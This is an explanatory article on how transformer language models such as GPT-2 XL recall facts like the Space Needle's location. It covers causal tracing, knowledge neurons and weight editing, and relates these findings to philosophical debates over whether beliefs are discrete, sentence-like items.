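# Localized factual associations in transformers, and whether they are discrete beliefs

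## How a transformer recalls a fact

A localized factual association is a link between a subject and something true of it that researchers can trace to particular parts of a language model. One example is the link between the Space Needle and Seattle. A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Most current ones are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and the model learns to complete factual sentences in the process, without anyone entering facts by hand. In the early 2020s, researchers began to trace some of these completions to particular layers and neurons, and to change individual completions by slightly altering the numbers. Their results bear on an older question in the philosophy of mind, which is whether beliefs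 are separate items, one for each thing believed, or are not so clearly separable.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) opens with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT models reliably complete with "Seattle". The model they studied most closely, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion parameters. It is small and old by present standards, but much of the detailed work on factual recall was done on it and on GPT-J, a similar model about four times the size.

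### From text to probabilities

The program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Unusual names tend to be split into several tokens. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes four tokens: Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, from a lookup table. GPT-2 adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence. After this step, the model works only with vectors, one for each position in the prompt.

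These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each block has two parts, attention and an MLP layer, and each part adds its output to the vector that is already there:

vector after the block = vector before the block + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, an experimenter can remove or replace one part's contribution and see how that affects the answer.

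Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, which work in parallel. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It multiplies the vectors at those positions by its own matrices and sums the results, weighted by their shares. At the final "of", for instance, a head might give "Needle" a share close to one, and the sum would then bring mostly information from the vector at "Needle" into the last position.

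In GPT-style models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Needle" can therefore include information from "The" and "Space", but not from "is located in the city of". The model computes the same vector there whether the sentence goes on to the tower's city, height or architect, so any information about the Space Needle that it retrieves at that position does not depend on which fact the sentence is about.

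An MLP layer (many papers call it a feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by one matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The numbers between the two matrices are the activations of the layer's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that the layer's output can be rewritten as a sum with one term per neuron. Each neuron has a fixed vector in the second matrix, and its activation sets how much of that vector goes into the total. In the simplest case, one neuron would become active only for the Space Needle, and its fixed vector would push the model towards "Seattle". Real neurons are rarely this specific. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a model's trained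 numbers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. This is one reason people have looked for stored facts there.

After the last block, the model uses only the vector at the final position, the one for "of". A last matrix turns this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, and "Seattle" gets the highest one.

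### How "Seattle" reaches the last position

The word "Seattle" is not in the prompt, so some part of the model must supply it. Geva and colleagues looked for that part in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, testing each model on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly. They describe recall in three steps.

The model first adds information about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. To see what this vector contained, Geva and colleagues converted it into scores over the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output, and looked at the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the middle and upper blocks, excluding common words, close to half of the fifty tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Most of this information came from the early MLP layers. Setting the output of ten consecutive early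 MLP layers to zero reduced the proportion of related tokens by about 88 percent on average, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

Meanwhile, the rest of the prompt ("is located in the city of") affects the last position. In higher blocks, attention then carries the answer there from the subject. The evidence for this order comes from experiments that cut off attention to parts of the prompt. Preventing the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in the middle and upper blocks reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Cutting off attention to the remaining tokens reduced it by 35 to 45 percent, and this effect occurred at earlier blocks.

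The last step selects the answer from many candidates. Just before it, the right answer was on average about 1,000th in the token ranking given by the subject's vector. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output of at least one block then ranked that answer first, compared with 31 percent for MLP layers. Some attention heads also seemed to store facts. In about 30 percent of the cases in which attention produced the answer, Geva and colleagues found a head whose own matrices linked the subject to it. So even in this one model, the early MLP layers are not the only place where information about the subject is stored.

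The three steps summarize what usually happens, but about a third of the prompts did not show the attention step. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports a further complication in prompts about which sport a person plays. Some attention heads bring up facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them, while others respond mainly to the relation and favour a range of suitable answers, such as any sport. The right answer scores highest because several such contributions add up, even if none of them singles it out.

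Other models divide the work differently. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found that early MLP layers contributed most to recall in GPT and LLaMA models, while early attention layers contributed more in Qwen and DeepSeek models. (The DeepSeek model in their main comparison is built on Qwen, so those two results are not fully independent.) *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports that in two multilingual models the MLP layers did much of the final extraction, which attention mostly does in GPT-2 XL. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that many newer models no longer use the plain two-matrix MLP layer. Some use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. The GPT-2 XL account is the best-studied example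 of factual recall, but it does not describe every transformer.

### Weights and activations

A running model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the entries of the table of token vectors, the attention matrices, and the two matrices in each MLP layer. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt, including the residual stream and the outputs of the neurons. They exist only while the model processes that prompt. After it finishes the Space Needle sentence, the vector it computed for the Space Needle no longer exists, and only the weights remain.

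The same prompt will produce "Seattle" again tomorrow, so the weights must somehow account for the answer. The dispute over belief is largely about how they do so. During a run, one can identify a vector and show that it carries information about Seattle. It is much less clear what the fact corresponds to when the model isn't running. There may be a separate item for this fact, a pattern spread over weights that also serve thousands of other facts, or only a disposition to give that answer when run.

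Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active in a person's thinking at the moment, from dispositional beliefs, which a person has even when asleep or thinking about something else. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, suggests that occurrent beliefs in a language model would correspond to activations and dispositional beliefs to associations in the weights. He gives the example of the basketball player Michael Jordan. In an idealized model, attention brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", an MLP layer combines the two into a single Michael Jordan feature (a direction in the space of vectors that stands for him), and the layer's second matrix converts this feature into others, such as "plays basketball". The weights store that last association even when the model is processing text that has nothing to do with Jordan.

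Beckmann offers this mapping as a suggestion to explore, and he acknowledges a general difficulty with describing computation as retrieval. One can describe multiplying a vector by a matrix either as using the input to retrieve stored information or as checking the input for patterns. The arithmetic is the same under both descriptions, so further evidence is needed to show that a given set of weights stores facts.

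Experimenters can change a transformer's activations, which affects only one run, or its weights, which affects every later prompt. Meng and colleagues did both. They used causal tracing, which restores activations one at a time in a damaged run, to find where the model recalls a fact. They then used ROME, a method for altering the weights of one MLP layer, to test whether they could change the fact there.

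### Changing a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The triple for the Space Needle prompt is (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the experimenter checks whether the model supplies the object. Many prompts can test the same triple, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and a model may complete some of them correctly and others incorrectly.

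When researchers write that a model "knows" a fact, they usually mean, at least initially, only that it gives the right object a high probability. Geva and colleagues counted a fact only if its object was the most probable of all tokens. Meng and colleagues often used a looser measure, whether the true object was more probable than one particular false one. Even by that measure, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false object a higher probability in about 22 percent of their test cases. Knowing a fact in this sense doesn't establish whether the model understands or believes the sentence.

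An edit is a change to a model's weights that aims to replace one fact and leave the rest alone. In an example from Meng and colleagues, the edit is meant to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, so it should complete the original prompt with "Paris". Writing "The Space Needle is now in Paris" at the top of a prompt, by contrast, would influence the activations for that prompt only. A good edit should also produce the new answer under other wordings of the same question, without changing the model's answers about where other Seattle buildings are.

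Suppose the edit has worked, so the model now places the Space Needle in Paris, and someone asks which country the tower is in. Since Paris is in France, the tower should be in France too. The edit did not change the triple (Paris, located in, France) or write (Space Needle, located in, France) into the weights. If the model answers "France", the edit has propagated, meaning that the change to one fact has spread to another that follows from it. Some papers call these changes ripple effects. If the model still answers "the United States", the edit has not propagated to that question.

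The way a transformer works doesn't guarantee that changing a subject's city from "Seattle" to a city abroad will also change its country, or that it won't. The model might infer the country from the city, so that the edit changes both. But the early MLP layers retrieve many attributes of a subject at once, and "United States" could be one of them, retrieved independently of "Seattle" and so unaffected by the edit.

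So researchers can find parts of a model that matter for a particular fact, and can change that fact by editing weights. There are three views on whether these results show that the model holds separate, sentence-like beliefs, built from reusable parts as a sentence is built from words. On the first view, they do, because the model stores facts as separate items that it can gain, lose or use independently, much as people do with beliefs according to the philosophical thesis of propositional modularity. On the second, the weights store only associations between words, so an edit changes which word tends to follow "Space Needle" without changing any belief about the tower. On the third, whether a model believes something depends on how coherent its answers and inferences are, and the way the weights store facts does not settle the question.

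## What a separately stored belief would be

The thesis that beliefs are separate items is central to an argument that people may not have beliefs at all. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) made this argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They were writing about an earlier generation of neural networks, which some psychologists had proposed as models of human memory, an approach called connectionism. They argued that if a certain kind of connectionist model was right, beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Philosophers call the view that there are no beliefs eliminativism about beliefs.

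A new theory of memory would not normally have such a drastic result. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that the planets they observed did not exist. Caloric, the fluid that physicists once identified with heat, turned out not to exist, because nothing in the later theory of moving molecules was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates these cases, so deciding takes judgement. They also assume that everyday talk about beliefs amounts to a theory, which some philosophers dispute. To argue that beliefs are like caloric, they had to describe what people ordinarily take beliefs to be and show that the networks contained nothing like that.

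### Propositional modularity

According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday psychology holds that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help to cause behaviour and other beliefs. They call this set of claims propositional modularity.

Ramsey and colleagues call a belief functionally discrete if a person can gain it, lose it or act on it separately from other beliefs. For example, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Ramsey and colleagues accept that a belief depends on other beliefs, since nobody could believe this about the keys without knowing something about cars, keys and refrigerators. They also accept that one belief often brings others with it. When someone tells Henry where the keys are, he may also conclude that they are not in the ignition. But he may not, and he could even keep searching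 the bedroom for a long time while believing that the keys are in the refrigerator. Everyday psychology thus allows for beliefs whose obvious consequences a person fails to draw, which matters later for edits that do not propagate.

The claim that beliefs have meanings is about how people use beliefs in explanations. Suppose a woman believes that her train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then hears that there is. Anyone who knows this can predict that she will expect a late train. The prediction relies only on what her beliefs are about, and it would hold for anyone else with the same beliefs, however different in other ways. So everyday psychology treats people who share a belief as a genuine group to which general laws apply.

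The example of Inspector Clouseau illustrates the causal claim. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough, but everyday psychology assumes that there is normally a fact about which one he used. He may have reasoned from the train alone, even though he had long believed that the hotel was closed. This requirement is stronger than the one in Henry's case. Besides being something Clouseau could lose separately, the belief about the hotel must be able to remain in place, unused, while he draws the conclusion from another belief.

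Most models of memory before connectionism easily met these requirements. In a semantic network (a diagram-like model of memory from the psychology of the 1960s and 1970s), each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node without changing the rest. When the program answers a question, the programmer can list the nodes it activated, and the node for "Cats have paws" may well not be among them.

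### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network in which, they argue, nothing corresponds to those nodes. Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit, and it learned to sort 16 propositions into true and false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six were false, such as "Cats have gills". Each proposition was encoded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "fur" was 00001111. Training adjusted the connection weights and an extra number, called a bias, for each hidden and output unit until every true proposition gave an output above 0.9 and every false one an output below 0.1.

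The trained network contains the information that dogs have fur, since it gives the right output for that proposition. But every proposition passes through the same four hidden units. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with two ones, so the weights from the first two input units are used for all sixteen propositions. Each proposition depends on many weights, each of which also helps with many other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Cats have fur" helped to produce the answer about dogs, although the same question does make sense for a semantic network.

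For comparison, Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the addition would be one new node. Network B's weights and biases differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks contain the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. They argue that these networks share no feature, in terms of weights and units, that would make them a genuine group. If human memory worked the same way, the people who believe that dogs have fur would not be a genuine group either.

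The comparison between the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B separately instead of teaching Network A one more proposition. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same list might also differ in many places. A more direct experiment would change one proposition in a trained network and check which other answers changed. Researchers later did roughly this with GPT models. Network A also had only four hidden units for sixteen propositions, so it had to use the same units for many propositions, and a larger network might not.

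### A conditional conclusion

Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if human memory works like Network A, then people have no beliefs, and they limit this claim to networks that meet three conditions. The network must spread its information so widely over its weights and biases that nobody can isolate the part that represents a given proposition. Its hidden units must not stand for recognizable things such as dogs or fur. And its designers must intend it as a theory of thinking itself, not of the machinery thinking runs on. Without this last condition the argument would fail, because a memory of separate sentences could run on a network of neurons, much as a word processor runs on a chip.

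In 1990, they thought it was too early to tell whether human memory meets these conditions. They also pointed out that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can reverse the argument and conclude that networks of this kind are the wrong model of human memory.

Ramsey and colleagues also used the conditional form of their thesis to answer critics who called Network A a toy. Some critics doubted that such a network could learn hundreds of thousands of propositions or draw inferences. Others pointed out that Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, whereas Network A would need extensive retraining to learn a new proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that if these networks cannot model memory, then the "if" part of the thesis is false and the thesis is not refuted. They added that Network A did generalize a little, since it gave the right answers for "Cats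 have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training list. Language models have since removed most of the doubt about scale, but they may or may not store what they learn in the way Network A does.

For a transformer, the question is whether the model itself contains anything that fits the everyday conception of belief, not which theory of human memory is right. Researchers can directly investigate how widely the model spreads its information and whether its units stand for recognizable things. If they found that GPT-2 XL stores its facts separately, the argument of Ramsey and colleagues would not apply to that model, but it would not be refuted.

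### Three places to look for separate beliefs

Several critics replied that Network A might contain separate beliefs. One version of this objection compares the network to the memory of a computer running a word processor. The computer may store pieces of a single sentence at scattered addresses, with complicated links between them, so someone looking through the memory would struggle to locate the sentence. The sentence is still functionally discrete, because a person who understood the system could erase it without changing any other sentence. A network's weights might likewise contain a hidden code with a separate entry for each proposition.

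Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, and that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument. They reply only that the critic has to show it is likely. The concession matters for the experiments on language models because it means discreteness does not depend on physical location. A fact spread over thousands of weights could still be discrete if some change to those weights removed it and nothing else, while one that depended on a single neuron would not be discrete if many other facts also depended on that neuron.

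Another suggestion is that the beliefs are patterns of activation, but these patterns don't last as beliefs do. When "Dogs have fur" goes into Network A, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and each of the other propositions produces its own four numbers. People keep their beliefs when they are not using them. Ramsey and colleagues note that most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they probably had not thought about it that day until they read the example. An activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition, and Network A can have only one at a time. A transformer holds many vectors at once, one for each position in the prompt, but these too disappear when the run ends.

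The third proposal avoids this difficulty by identifying a belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern. Network A is always disposed to produce those four numbers when given "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is soluble even when there is no water nearby. Some critics added that dispositional beliefs would be these dispositions, and occurrent beliefs would be the patterns. Beckmann similarly suggests that a language model's dispositional beliefs are in its weights and its occurrent beliefs are in its activations.

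Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but deny that they are separate as Clouseau's beliefs are. Clouseau can use his belief about the train without using his belief about the hotel. Network A has a disposition for each proposition, but the same weights produce all of them, so Ramsey and colleagues see no clear sense in which one disposition could contribute to an answer while another did not. This reply depends on how the network stores information. If one group of weights produced the response about the train and another the response about the hotel, an experimenter could disable either group and see whether Clouseau's conclusion changed. The reply also assumes that beliefs must be separable, which philosophers who define belief by a person's overall dispositions need not accept.

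### The demand for sentence-like structure

Beliefs can be propositionally modular without resembling sentences. Ramsey and colleagues count semantic networks as modular, along with memories that store sentences or rules for what to do in given conditions. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), require more structure. They argue that people think in a "language of thought", in which complex internal representations are built from smaller ones. As in a sentence, the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Mental processes also have to respond to this structure, or it would make no difference to what a person thinks.

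To explain the difference, they compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works for any pair of statements, however complicated. The other machine is a small network in which activating a node labelled "A and B" activates a node labelled "A". It makes the same inference, but the node for "A" is not a part of the node for "A and B". To infer C from "C and D" as well, the network needs another pair of nodes and another connection.

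Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for the language of thought is that human thinking is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. If each thought were a single unstructured item, it would be a mystery why nobody has one ability without the other. Systematicity concerns what a person can think, so someone may still believe that John loves the girl and doubt that she loves him. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network, except perhaps in how it is implemented.

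They also warn against confusing a distributed representation with a structured one. Suppose a network represents the Space Needle by a pattern over a thousand units. The pattern has a thousand parts, but it is sentence-like only if some of those parts have their own meanings that contribute to the meaning of the whole.

Connectionists disputed the premise that their networks had no structured representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to several attempts to build such representations into neural networks. *Systematicity redux* describes a dilemma for such attempts. A network that cannot explain systematic thought is inadequate as a theory of the mind, while one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought. Finding that a particular language model implements a language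 of thought would still be a discovery about that model. Matrix multiplication does not prevent trained weights from implementing sentence-like structure, so whether they do is an empirical question.

Much early artificial intelligence research relied on an assumption that Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, named the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any intelligent machine must contain structures that outside observers would naturally read as statements of what the machine knows. These structures must also help produce the behaviour that shows this knowledge, and must do so through their form alone, whatever anyone takes them to mean. For example, if a program knows that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, it should contain a structure that represents this fact and helps produce its answers about where dinosaurs lived and why they died out.

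The structures work through their form because the part of the program that processes them has no access to their meanings. When an interpreter for the programming language Lisp receives an instruction to add 2 and 3, it returns 5 without understanding that the numeral "2" stands for a number. According to Smith, most artificial intelligence researchers of the time accepted the hypothesis. He saw no reason to believe that every intelligent system must work this way, and doubted even that one could be built to do so.

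Some programs were designed to satisfy the hypothesis, whether or not it is true of all intelligent systems. One of Smith's examples is the Advice Taker, which the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in the late 1950s. HOPL's *Advice Taker*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, includes McCarthy's abstract, which describes a program that draws immediate conclusions from a list of premises written in a formal language. Some conclusions are statements, and others are commands that the program carries out.

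A stored premise in a program of this kind is a very clear case of a separate, sentence-like item. A programmer can add or delete one line of the list. The same symbol for the hotel appears in every premise about the hotel, and the program applies general rules to these premises to reach new ones. One can also find out which premises led to a conclusion. Another program that Smith mentions, Jon Doyle's TMS, kept explicit records of the reasons for each conclusion and used them in further reasoning. If Clouseau were such a program, one could look up whether he had relied on the premise about the hotel or the one about the train.

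### Four tests

The premises in the Advice Taker's list have several properties at once, which makes it easy to overlook that the properties are independent. A language model might have some of them and lack others, so it helps to ask about each one separately. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the four tests are:

- Discreteness: can the model gain, lose or use this fact while its other facts stay as they are?
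- Causal role: does the state that supposedly stores the fact help to produce the model's answers about where the tower is?
- Sentence-like structure: does that state consist of reusable parts, such as one for the Space Needle and one for being located in a place, whose arrangement fixes what it means?
- Inferential role: does the state help lead the model to other conclusions that follow, such as that the tower is in the United States, and to reject those that conflict with it?

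Something can be discrete without being sentence-like. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorizing whole phrases from a phrase book. This person can learn or forget any phrase without affecting the rest, and can use "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" to tell people where the cat is. The phrase therefore passes the tests of discreteness and causal role. But the learner has memorized it as a single unit, so they may not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

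A label in a diagram of a network, such as "A and B", has the structure of a sentence but no causal role. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the network would run exactly the same way if someone changed all its labels. Similarly, if a researcher finds a neuron that is active for the Space Needle and names it "the Space Needle is in Seattle", the structure of that name is no evidence that anything in the neuron has the same structure.

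A sentence in a word processor fails a different test, because the program draws no inferences from it. Someone who types "The morning train is out of service" can delete it without disturbing the rest of the document. The sentence consists of reusable words, and it affects what appears on the screen and on paper. But storing it will never lead the word processor to conclude that a butler who claims to have taken the train is lying, although a person who reads it might conclude that.

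Inferential role can also be partial. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a possible network that can infer that John went to the store from the premise that John and Mary went, but not from the premise that John, Mary and Susan went. The nodes for these two premises could be separate, and the one that works clearly has a causal role. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that a real mind that can make one of these inferences can always make the other. If a model may have such gaps, an experimenter can't conclude much from one correct inference and has to test a range of consequences.

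Network A comes closest to drawing inferences from facts it does not store discretely. After training on other facts about dogs and cats, it correctly answered whether cats have legs, yet Ramsey and colleagues found no part of it that stood for any one of those facts. This is generalization from similar cases, a much weaker kind of inference than Clouseau's reasoning about the butler. Still, it means a model could draw some correct conclusions from what it has learned without storing any of it as separate items.

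## The case for separate storage: locating facts in neurons and layers

Ramsey, Stich and Garon found no part of Network A that stood for any single proposition. Thirty years later, researchers studying transformers reported finding such parts in individual neurons and in a band of middle layers. Their results are the best evidence for the localist view, which holds that a model stores facts as separate items in identifiable places.

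### MLP layers as memories

The formula for an MLP layer closely resembles the formula for a key-value memory, a network component that other researchers had designed for storing and looking up information. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used this resemblance to interpret the layer. With one term per neuron, its output is

MLP(x) = σ(x · k₁)v₁ + σ(x · k₂)v₂ + …

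Here k₁ is the row of the first matrix that feeds neuron 1, and v₁ is the neuron's fixed vector in the second matrix. When the input vector x closely matches k₁, the product x · k₁ is large, so the layer adds a large amount of v₁ to its output. Geva and colleagues therefore call k₁ a key and v₁ a value.

This formula describes any MLP layer, even an untrained one, so it doesn't by itself show that the layer has stored anything. To find out what the keys of a trained model respond to, Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer language model from 2019 trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled ten of the 4,096 keys in each layer and, for each key, collected the 25 passages of training text that activated its neuron most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25.

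They found at least one pattern for every key. A neuron in layer 13, for example, responded to text that broke off partway through a time range, such as "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until". Another, in layer 6, responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases". In the lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, often just the last word, while from layer 10 up they more often concerned meaning or topic.

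Geva and colleagues then converted each value into scores over the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final output. The top-scoring word for one value in layer 15 was "part", which was also the next word in 92 percent of the fifty passages that most activated the matching key, as in "owing in large part". But even in the upper layers, a value's top word was the next word in the passage that most activated its key for at most 3.5 percent of neurons, compared with about 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

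These results support the idea that neurons link patterns in the text to likely continuations. They are weaker evidence that neurons store facts, since "owing in large part" is a common phrase rather than a fact. The layer's prediction also usually depended on a combination of neurons. A typical passage activated hundreds of them in each layer, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value.

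Localists take the formula to show how an MLP layer could store facts separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which one large weight links a neuron for the Golden Gate Bridge to a number in the layer's output that stands for being in San Francisco. Setting that weight to zero would remove this fact and no other, so the fact would clearly be discrete. To show that real models even roughly match this example, researchers had to look for the neurons responsible for particular facts.

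### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, and each position can attend to the words on both sides of it. The prompt "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, for example, can test the triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin). The version they used had 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, about 37,000 in total. They examined these neurons' activations at the blank, where the model predicts the answer.

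Their method gives each neuron a score for how much it contributes to the right answer. It starts from w̄, the neuron's normal activation for the prompt. It then sets the neuron to zero, raises it gradually back to w̄, and adds up the changes in the probability P of the right answer along the way:

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄)/∂w] dα

Here α is the fraction of its normal activation that the neuron has reached, and ∂P/∂w is the rate at which the probability changes at that point. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in twenty steps. With the exact integral, the score equals the probability at the normal activation minus the probability with the neuron at zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 60 percent normally and 50 percent with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.10.

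A neuron can score highly for reasons mostly unrelated to the fact, such as helping with the grammar of one sentence. Dai and colleagues therefore used several wordings of each fact, about nine on average. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that recurred in a large enough share of the wordings, initially 70 percent, and called these knowledge neurons.

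Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.1 knowledge neurons per fact in BERT, but the number is small by design, since for each relation they adjusted the required share of wordings until the average fell between two and five. Comparing the neurons of different facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average, while two with different relations shared only 0.09. When they instead picked neurons by how active the neurons were, the overlaps were much larger, at 2.9 and 1.9 respectively.

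A localist could see a hint of sentence-like structure in this overlap: the neurons shared by several capitals may stand for the relation "capital of", and the others for particular countries or cities. But the shared neurons might only make city names more likely, and Dai and colleagues did not test whether the neurons combine as the parts of a sentence do.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. The same interventions on neurons chosen for their high activation changed the probability by less than 2 percent. Knowledge neurons therefore have a causal role that other highly active neurons mostly lack. The percentages are relative, so a probability of 50 percent would fall only to about 35 percent. Most of the model's support for the answer remained when the knowledge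 neurons were set to zero. That support may come from neurons that the selection thresholds excluded, or the fact may not be confined to any small group of neurons.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web to see which ones activated the neurons. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital had an average activation of about 6.4 for a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.3 for one calling it the most iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences name the city and the country, so the neurons were responding to more than the two names appearing together. They may have been responding to the word "capital", though. The paper also gives such examples for only three facts.

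Researchers have since looked for knowledge neurons in other models. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports a new method for finding them in a model that processes images as well as text. Suppressing the neurons this method selected weakened the target knowledge more than suppressing those selected by an earlier method, but it also did more damage to other knowledge.

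### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues located facts differently, using a method called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, several times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They damaged the model's information about the subject and looked for internal states that would restore the answer.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the vector at every position after every layer. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds strong random noise to the subject's token vectors before they enter the first layer. The words "is in downtown" stay intact, so the prompt still calls for a city, but the noise removes much of the information about which building the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

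The restored run uses the same noise, but at one position and one layer the experimenter replaces the damaged vector with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes the rest as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that helps to produce it. Repeating this for every position and layer shows where such information is present during the run.

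Meng and colleagues define two quantities by subtraction:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

P is the probability of the right answer in each run. If P is 60 percent in the clean run, 10 percent in the corrupted run and 35 percent after one state is restored, the total effect is 50 percentage points. The restored state has an indirect effect of 25 points, so restoring it recovers half of the probability that the noise removed.

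They applied the method to 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27 percent to about 8.5 percent, which they report as an average total effect of 18.6 points. Two places on the map stood out. One was the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other, which Meng and colleagues present as a new discovery, was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The most effective single state there, at layer 15, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. (An appendix gives the restored probability at this layer as 15.0 percent, which implies an effect of only about 6.5 points, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

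Meng and colleagues restored only the attention outputs or only the MLP outputs to separate their contributions to that vector. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, the MLP outputs had an indirect effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The evidence therefore points to a band of MLP layers but does not identify a single layer within it.

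They also checked whether the restored vectors worked through the MLP layers. They again restored a vector at the last subject token, but kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one in the higher layers helped almost as much as before. Fixing the attention outputs instead produced no such contrast. A natural explanation is that the early vectors identify the Space Needle but don't yet carry much information about Seattle. The middle MLP layers add this information, so the later vectors can pass it on without those layers.

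Some facts did not fit the average pattern. When the model placed the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric in Tokyo, the important state was at "Mitsubishi", and the last token, "Electric", mattered little. The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame". The model may have guessed from the French title without recalling anything about the woman. Meng and colleagues selected prompts by whether the model named the right object, so the sample may include other correct guesses.

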